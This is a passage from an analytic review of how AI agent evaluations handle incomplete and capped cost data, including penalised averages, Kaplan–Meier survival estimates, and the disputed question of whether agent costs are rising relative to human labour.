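Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, used two numbers per model instead of one to predict scores in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks that was 23.3 percent full. When they hid some of the known scores and predicted them, the median error was 4.6 points. This is good evidence that scores are predictable, but the test could only use published scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that popular models and benchmarks are overrepresented in the published scores, so predictions for the emptier parts of the table may be worse.

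Two leaderboards may have no agent in common even when the same language models and harnesses appear on both. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) creates many more links between leaderboards by splitting an agent's ability into one part for the model and one for the harness. The paper uses this split to predict success. Using it for costs would be risky because it assumes that a harness has the same effect with every model. In Liu and Han's experiments, OpenCode was the cheapest harness with one model and the most expensive with another.

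Another option is to use only rankings. Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, argue that dropping incomplete tasks or systems can bias a comparison. For each task, they average over every complete ranking that agrees with the recorded results. On tasks 1 to 3 of the incomplete table, C beats A, and B could come first, second or third. On tasks 4 to 6, A beats B, and C could come anywhere. The average ranks are 1.67 for C, 2.00 for A and 2.33 for B. This method doesn't assume constant cost ratios, but it ignores the size of the differences, so it would be a poor way to predict a bill.

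### Penalised averages for capped attempts

Cost data are incomplete in a different way when an attempt reaches a cost cap. The evaluator knows what the attempt cost, but only that a solution would have cost more than the cap.

Competitions between solvers, which are programs for hard logical problems, have the same difficulty with running time. They often use a penalised average runtime, or PAR, which counts each unsolved problem as a multiple of the time limit. For costs, with a penalty factor k, it would be

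PAR-k = (total cost of solved tasks + k × cap × number of unsolved tasks) / number of tasks

The SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* page specifies PAR-2, so in the main track, with its 5,000-second limit, an unsolved problem counts as 10,000 seconds. Researchers who study how to choose between solvers often use PAR-10. The PB26 competition adopted PAR-2 for its main rankings in 2026. Previously, it ranked solvers by the number of problems solved and used time only to break ties.

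With a $5 cap, the complete invented table gives these results:

| | Tasks solved | PAR-1 | PAR-2 | PAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5 | $1.98 | $2.82 | $9.48 |
| Agent B | 3 | $2.71 | $5.21 | $25.21 |
| Agent C | 4 | $1.83 | $3.49 | $16.83 |

C is the cheapest by PAR-1, but A is the cheapest with any penalty factor above about 1.2. Changing the factor doesn't always change the order, but it can still change the ratios between scores. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) compared three approaches on 240 problems, and their order was the same with factors of 1, 2 and 10, but the worst score was 3.6 times the best by PAR-1 and 5.3 times the best by PAR-10.

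A penalised average doesn't measure actual spending and can move in the opposite direction. Raising A's cap from $3 to $5 increases its spending from $8.90 to $11.90 but lowers its PAR-10 from $10.48 to $9.48, because A now solves task 5. *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (2022) points out this effect and calls the penalty factor arbitrary. Scores from benchmarks with different caps also can't be compared directly, since the same factor gives a different dollar penalty.

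However, leaving out the penalty can reward unreliable behaviour. *ParamILS* (2014) describes a tool that tunes a solver's settings automatically. When the tool minimised the median running time, it chose settings that timed out on a large share of problems, though fewer than half. It chose more reliable settings when it minimised the mean.

For agents, a failure could count as what the agent spent plus the cost of the fallback, such as the developer's $50 fee in the cost-of-pass example. Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration*, take this idea further for solvers. Users state how much a result is worth after any running time, and the method looks for the settings with the highest expected value. Both approaches are borrowed from work on running times, and the published examples don't cover agents' bills.

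### Censored costs

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They know only that those patients survived past the end of the study. They call such data right-censored and use methods known as survival analysis to handle them.

Tornede, Wever and colleagues (2020), in *Run2Survive*, applied these methods to solvers. In some of the datasets they used, more than 70 percent of the running times were censored. They explain that treating a capped run as finished at the cap underestimates running times, and that dropping capped runs can do the same because it removes the long ones.

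The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which *Clinicians' Interpretation and Preferences for Survival Data Visualisation* (2025) sets out for medical data, avoids both errors. For agents, it estimates the share of attempts that are still without a solution after spending a given amount. Each time an attempt succeeds, the evaluator multiplies the current share by

(n − d) / n

where n is the number of attempts still running just before that point and d is the number that succeed there. A capped attempt counts in n until it reaches its cap and then drops out.

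Suppose agent A had a $1 cap on tasks 1, 3 and 5 and a $5 cap on tasks 2, 4 and 6:

| Spent so far | Event | Attempts still running | Share without a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | Solves task 1 | 6 | 83% |
| $0.30 | Solves task 2 | 5 | 67% |
| $0.40 | Solves task 3 | 4 | 50% |
| $1.00 | Reaches the cap on task 5 | 3 | 50% |
| $2.00 | Solves task 4 | 2 | 25% |
| $5.00 | Reaches the cap on task 6 | 1 | 25% |

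On a graph of the last column against spending, the area under the line up to $5 estimates the mean cost per attempt if every task had a $5 cap. The estimate is $1.90, close to the true $1.98. Averaging all six amounts spent gives $1.48, and averaging only the amounts for the four successes gives $0.73.

The method assumes that attempts stopped by a low cap would have gone on to do as well as those that continued. This is reasonable if the caps are unrelated to task difficulty, but it would be wrong if the evaluator had set lower caps for easier tasks.

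Kaplan–Meier also can't estimate anything beyond the highest cap. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), a weaker model solved 11.1 percent of its tasks without a cap but none with a cap. All 108 capped runs used up their budget. From the capped runs alone, nobody could tell this model from one that would never solve anything.

To go further, an evaluator has to assume a shape for the distribution of costs. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) adapts a method by Schmee and Hahn to solvers. The method fits a model, replaces each capped value with the average the model predicts for values above the cap, and repeats until the results settle. The same procedure could be added to the model with agent and task effects. But Tornede and colleagues found that it often did no better than using the capped values directly. They object that it usually assumes a bell curve, although solver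 running times tend to have heavy tails. The same objection applies to agents, whose costs also have heavy tails.

Researchers have begun to apply survival analysis to agents, but so far seldom to their costs. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses Kaplan–Meier curves for the number of steps, up to a limit of 20, before an agent takes an action that ends the episode.

### Why giving up is different

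A failed attempt may end before reaching its cap because the agent submits a wrong answer or stops by itself, as B did on task 4 after spending $3.00. The cost of such an attempt isn't censored, because the agent wouldn't have spent more under a higher cap. Censoring occurs when the cap interrupts an attempt that might have succeeded with more money.

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts, gives up on six after spending $0.10 on each, and solves the other four for $1.00 each. If the evaluator treats the six as censored, only four attempts remain at $1.00 and all four succeed, so the estimated share without a solution falls to zero. The agent appears to solve every task for $1.00, although it solved only 40 percent. This estimate holds only if the six abandoned attempts would have gone as well as the other four, but the agent probably gave up on them because they were going badly.

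Giving up is what statisticians call a competing risk, an event that prevents the one being studied, which here is success. The evaluator should record it as a separate outcome and report, for each level of spending, the share of attempts that have succeeded, the share that have ended in failure and the share still running. In this example, at $1.00, 40 percent of attempts have succeeded, 60 percent have ended in failure and none are still running.

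Even attempts that do reach a cap may have had little chance of success. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) asked agents to build cheap programs that could do a language model's work, with a budget of 5 million tokens. When the researchers extended the runs that had used up their budget, some improved greatly, and GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its score on one task. Most of the programs still did worse than the underlying model alone. Other agents produced poor programs without running out of budget, so a higher cap would not have helped them.

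## A disputed case: are agents becoming costlier relative to human labour?

New agents can do longer tasks than old ones, and they cost more to run. But longer tasks also cost more when people do them. If last year's agent did tasks that take a person one hour for $5 each, and this year's does eight-hour tasks for $40 each, the cost per task has risen eightfold, but the cost per hour of equivalent human work is still $5. Two analyses of that hourly cost used data from the same organisation and reached opposite conclusions, largely because they summarised the costs differently.

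### Time horizons and human pay

The data come from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an agent completes half the time. Agents attempted 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between one second and about 30 hours. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

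p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero, so the horizon h is the value of t at which the chance of success is 50 percent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, h was 59 minutes.

Kwa and colleagues also compared the cost of agent runs with the cost of human labour, using the average pay of a Google engineer at one grade, $143.61 an hour. More than 80 percent of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have cost. This figure excludes failed runs. It also pools all the successful ones, so it can't show whether agents were getting cheaper or more expensive relative to people.

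### Ord's hourly costs

The philosopher Toby Ord looked for that trend in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). Ord defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task right at its horizon, divided by the length of the horizon. Ord couldn't use METR's total spending as the task cost, because METR keeps running a model until its performance stops improving and sometimes spends many times more than it needs to.

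Ord instead used a METR chart of the horizon that each model reaches with a given budget per task. Dividing the budget by the horizon gives dollars per hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour at a horizon of 45 minutes (about $10 per task) and $120 an hour at two hours (about $240 per task). Making the horizon 2.7 times as long therefore took about 25 times as much money.

Ord calls the cheapest point on each model's curve its sweet spot. Hourly costs at these points ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Ord also marked a saturation point, where a 10 percent larger budget lengthens the horizon by only 1 percent. Hourly costs were much higher near the top of the curves, reaching $13 for Grok 4 at the start of its plateau and $350 for o3 at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

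Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both the sweet spots and the saturation points. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, new agents would be too expensive to use at their full horizons when first released, and practical use would fall further behind METR's trend over time.

The $350 figure is the weakest part of the case. METR based its cost estimates for OpenAI's newer reasoning models on the costs of o1, an older and particularly expensive model. Ord pointed this out, suspected that the true costs were several times lower, and advised readers not to rely heavily on the comparison with human pay. A later METR chart that used tokens instead of dollars showed a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others, which also suggests that METR's cost estimates were too high.

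The chart also covered only a few models, and some of them didn't submit their answers until the budget had almost run out, so their curves looked flat while they were still making progress. In a later discussion of the essay, Ord said the data were enough to raise the question but not really to answer it.

### The reply: a median over successes

A 2026 reply to Ord used METR's records of individual runs to estimate the cost of each run from its token count, then divided that by the cost of paying a person to do the same task. For each model, it included only tasks the model had solved that were between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as the model's horizon. The median ratio for recent frontier models was about 3 percent, with no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

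The reply's main objection to Ord is that the budget and the horizon belong to different tasks. By Ord's method, GPT-5 needs a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of one to two hours, but its median cost when it solved tasks of that length was $1.29. The budget is higher because the horizon comes from a curve fitted to tasks of all lengths. Successes on four-hour tasks lengthen the horizon, so the budget must cover them. The method then divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours.

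That mismatch alone would inflate the hourly cost by a factor of 2.5. The rest of the gap arises because a budget is a ceiling and a median is a typical value. Agent A in the invented cost table shows the difference. With a cap of $4 per task, A still solves tasks 1 to 5:

| Summary of agent A's costs with a $4 cap | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lowest cap at which A solves all five tasks | $4.00 |
| Median cost of a success | $0.40 |
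| Mean cost per attempt | $1.82 |
| Spend per solution | $2.18 |

Ord's method is like using the first row as the cost of a task, and the reply's method is like using the second. The figure in the first row is ten times the figure in the second, and A's real spending lies between them.

Across METR's models, the reply's version of Ord's method gave between $5 and $59 an hour, which was 9 to 64 times the median hourly cost of successes near each model's horizon. An error that varies so much between models could create or hide a trend, so this is a serious objection to Ord's conclusion that costs are rising, as well as to the $350 figure. Even these inflated figures were all below the $120 that a person costs. But they don't exactly correct Ord's figures, because the reply used the budget at which a model reaches 95 percent of its full horizon instead of Ord's saturation point.

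### What the successes leave out

The 3 percent figure has the opposite bias. An agent fails about half the tasks at its horizon, by definition, and the median ignores what those failures cost. With equal numbers of successes and failures, spend per solution is the cost of a success plus the cost of a failure. If successes cost 3 percent of human pay on average, the results are:

| Cost of a failure compared with a success | Spend per solution, as a share of human pay |
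|---|---|
| The same | 6% |
| 2.4 times, as in the Microsoft and Berkeley SWE-bench runs | 10% |
| 6.6 times, as for GPT-6 Astra on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | 23% |
| 32 times | About 100% |

The table treats a median as if it were a mean. In the TraceLab logs, the mean cost of a request was about three times the median. If the same ratio held here, every figure in the second column would triple. The third row would then be 68 percent of what a person costs, which is no longer negligible.

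When the reply included failures in the calculation, the ratios rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which had spent heavily on tasks they failed, and hardly changed for most other models. METR's generous budgets may explain part of that increase. The reply also repeated the calculation at the horizon for 80 percent success, where fewer failures are left out. Agents there still cost far less than humans, and the ratios showed no upward trend, though o1-preview and o1 were notably more expensive.

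However, retrying often doesn't help. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A company might therefore try the agent once and give the failures to a person. At the horizon, where the agent fails half the time, if each attempt costs 3 percent of human pay, the total is 3 + 50 = 53 percent of the cost of using only people, ignoring the cost of checking. Trying the agent first saves money as long as an attempt costs less than half of what a person would. At Ord's $120 an hour, GPT-5 would be too expensive, and the company would pay 50 percent more than if it had used only people. At the reply's figure, GPT-5 costs well under half of what a person would, so trying it first saves money.

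### Does choosing different tasks hide a trend?

The reply compares models on different sets of tasks, because each model has its own horizon and its own successes. Its author accepts that models may solve the cheaper tasks of any given length, and therefore relies more on the trend than on the 3 percent. This is reasonable, because every model fails about half the tasks near its horizon, so dropping failures removes a similar share for each. The author also found that the longer tasks a model solves don't cost more, relative to human pay, than the shorter ones it solves. This is weaker evidence because, as the author says, models fail more of the longer tasks and may solve only the cheap ones.

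The obvious alternative is to use only tasks that every model solved. The author rejects this because weak models solve only very short tasks, so the comparison would cover only five-minute jobs. Comparing each model only with the one before it, on tasks both solved, would also shrink the task set, but less, and would keep more of the long tasks.

A comparison on fixed tasks shows whether the same work is getting cheaper, but Ord was asking about the longest tasks that each new model can do. In a post responding to Ord, Epoch AI argues that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly. Even if that is right, the longest tasks could still be getting more expensive relative to human labour.

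The reply's best evidence is a test that keeps the failures. It sets a limit on spending as a fraction of human pay, and counts a run as successful only if the agent solves the task within that limit. The chance of this is

P(solved and affordable) = P(solved) × P(affordable, if solved)

The "affordable horizon" is the longest task for which this chance is at least 50 percent. The horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was unlimited or capped at a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of human pay. If progress had depended on spending an ever larger share of human pay, the horizon should have grown more slowly under the tighter caps.

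Those limits exclude some expensive models, so the trend describes the cheaper part of the frontier. It is still relevant to employers, because they can choose the cheaper models. Overall, the evidence favours the reply on both the level and the trend, but the 3 percent figure is too low an estimate of the cost of a solved task.

### Prices, small samples and the human side

The costs in the reply are estimates. METR's data gave only a total token count for most runs, so the author multiplied it by the average of the input and output prices. This method would give $24.24 for the attempt priced at $1.66 in the first section, because most of that attempt's tokens came from the cache. The author checked a few runs for which METR had recorded exact costs and found the approximation reasonable, so the errors for METR's runs are probably much smaller than in this example. But they may vary between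 models, which would affect the trend.

One known error favours the reply. The price list it used has Claude 3.5 Sonnet at twice Anthropic's price, and overstating the cost of an older model makes a rise in costs harder to see.

The samples are also small. METR's original data included only 14 tasks that take people one to four hours. If their lengths were evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, about five would fall within the reply's range for a given model, and the model would solve two or three of them. METR's current task set is larger, but METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable even with that set. The models also ran in different harnesses. According to the reply, harnesses would have to change costs manyfold to affect the trend, but in Liu and Han's experiments one model cost three to four times as much in one harness as in another.

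The human costs are no more reliable. METR usually times several people on a task and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so the human figure also leaves out the cost of failures. For the main group of tasks in the original study, METR kept 286 of about 460 human attempts after removing failures and attempts with other problems. Counting the time people spent on failures would make them look more expensive relative to agents.

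The choice of person to compare the agent with has a larger effect in the other direction. METR times skilled contractors who don't know the codebase. Kwa and colleagues found that, on real issues from one of METR's own repositories, these contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If both were paid at the same rate, an agent that cost 3 percent as much as a contractor would cost 15 to 54 percent as much as a maintainer. The range is very rough because it comes from only five issues, but a company that already employs people who know its code should expect to save far less than 97 percent.

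### Equal spending on one task

METR (2026) has since proposed a measure that compares what an agent and a person achieve with the same money. The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as the person. In a survey of such measures, METR defines it as

sup {x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

where s_A(x) and s_H(x) are the scores that the agent and the person reach after spending x dollars, and "sup" means the upper limit of the set. The idea is that agents make fast progress at first and then stall, while people keep improving.

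METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the shortest time. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours to make training 1 percent faster, based on interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's estimates of the work behind each record. At $150 an hour, that work costs roughly $2,500. Six models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, each with up to $10,000 for tokens and computing time.

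GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300, with Opus 4.8 the highest. With a budget of $3,300, either Opus 4.8 or a person would be expected to make training about 1.3 percent faster. With a larger budget, the person would do better.

This design avoids the main problems in the earlier dispute. The agent and the humans work on the same task, so the task mix can't differ. The agent's cost includes its failed attempts, and the human estimate also includes failed ideas, which took up most of the contributors' time. The measure uses the whole curve, so nobody has to choose a budget in advance.

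However, the result depends heavily on the estimated cost of human progress:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the cost of human labour changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120, and at the lowest labour cost GPT-5.5 has the longer horizon. METR notes that the measure can be unstable when the two curves have similar slopes, because a small shift in either one moves the crossing point a long way.

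The $2,500 figure is probably too low because METR left out time spent on background thinking and discussion. One contributor reported about 500 hours of this over a year in which they set 18 records, or about 28 hours per record. That is more than the direct work the two contributors reported for six of their records, which averaged 24 hours per record. METR also left out computing costs, but these were only about $3,000 to $4,000 per contributor across all their records.

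The speedrun suits the measure because its score is continuous and people have steadily improved it. Most coding benchmarks mark each task pass or fail, so an agent's score on one attempt can't rise smoothly with spending. An evaluator could use the share of tasks solved as the score, but the result would again depend on which tasks were chosen and how they were weighted.

The measure also fails if an agent beats people at every budget, because the curves then never cross. In that case, METR suggests dividing the human cost of reaching a fixed score by the agent's cost of reaching it, which is the inverse of the reply's cost ratio. Neither measure covers people working with agents, which METR expects could achieve more than either alone.

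On this task, some newer models could compete with people at budgets where GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 achieved nothing. That is the opposite of what Ord feared, but it is only one task, and the news site The Decoder points out that METR didn't test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.
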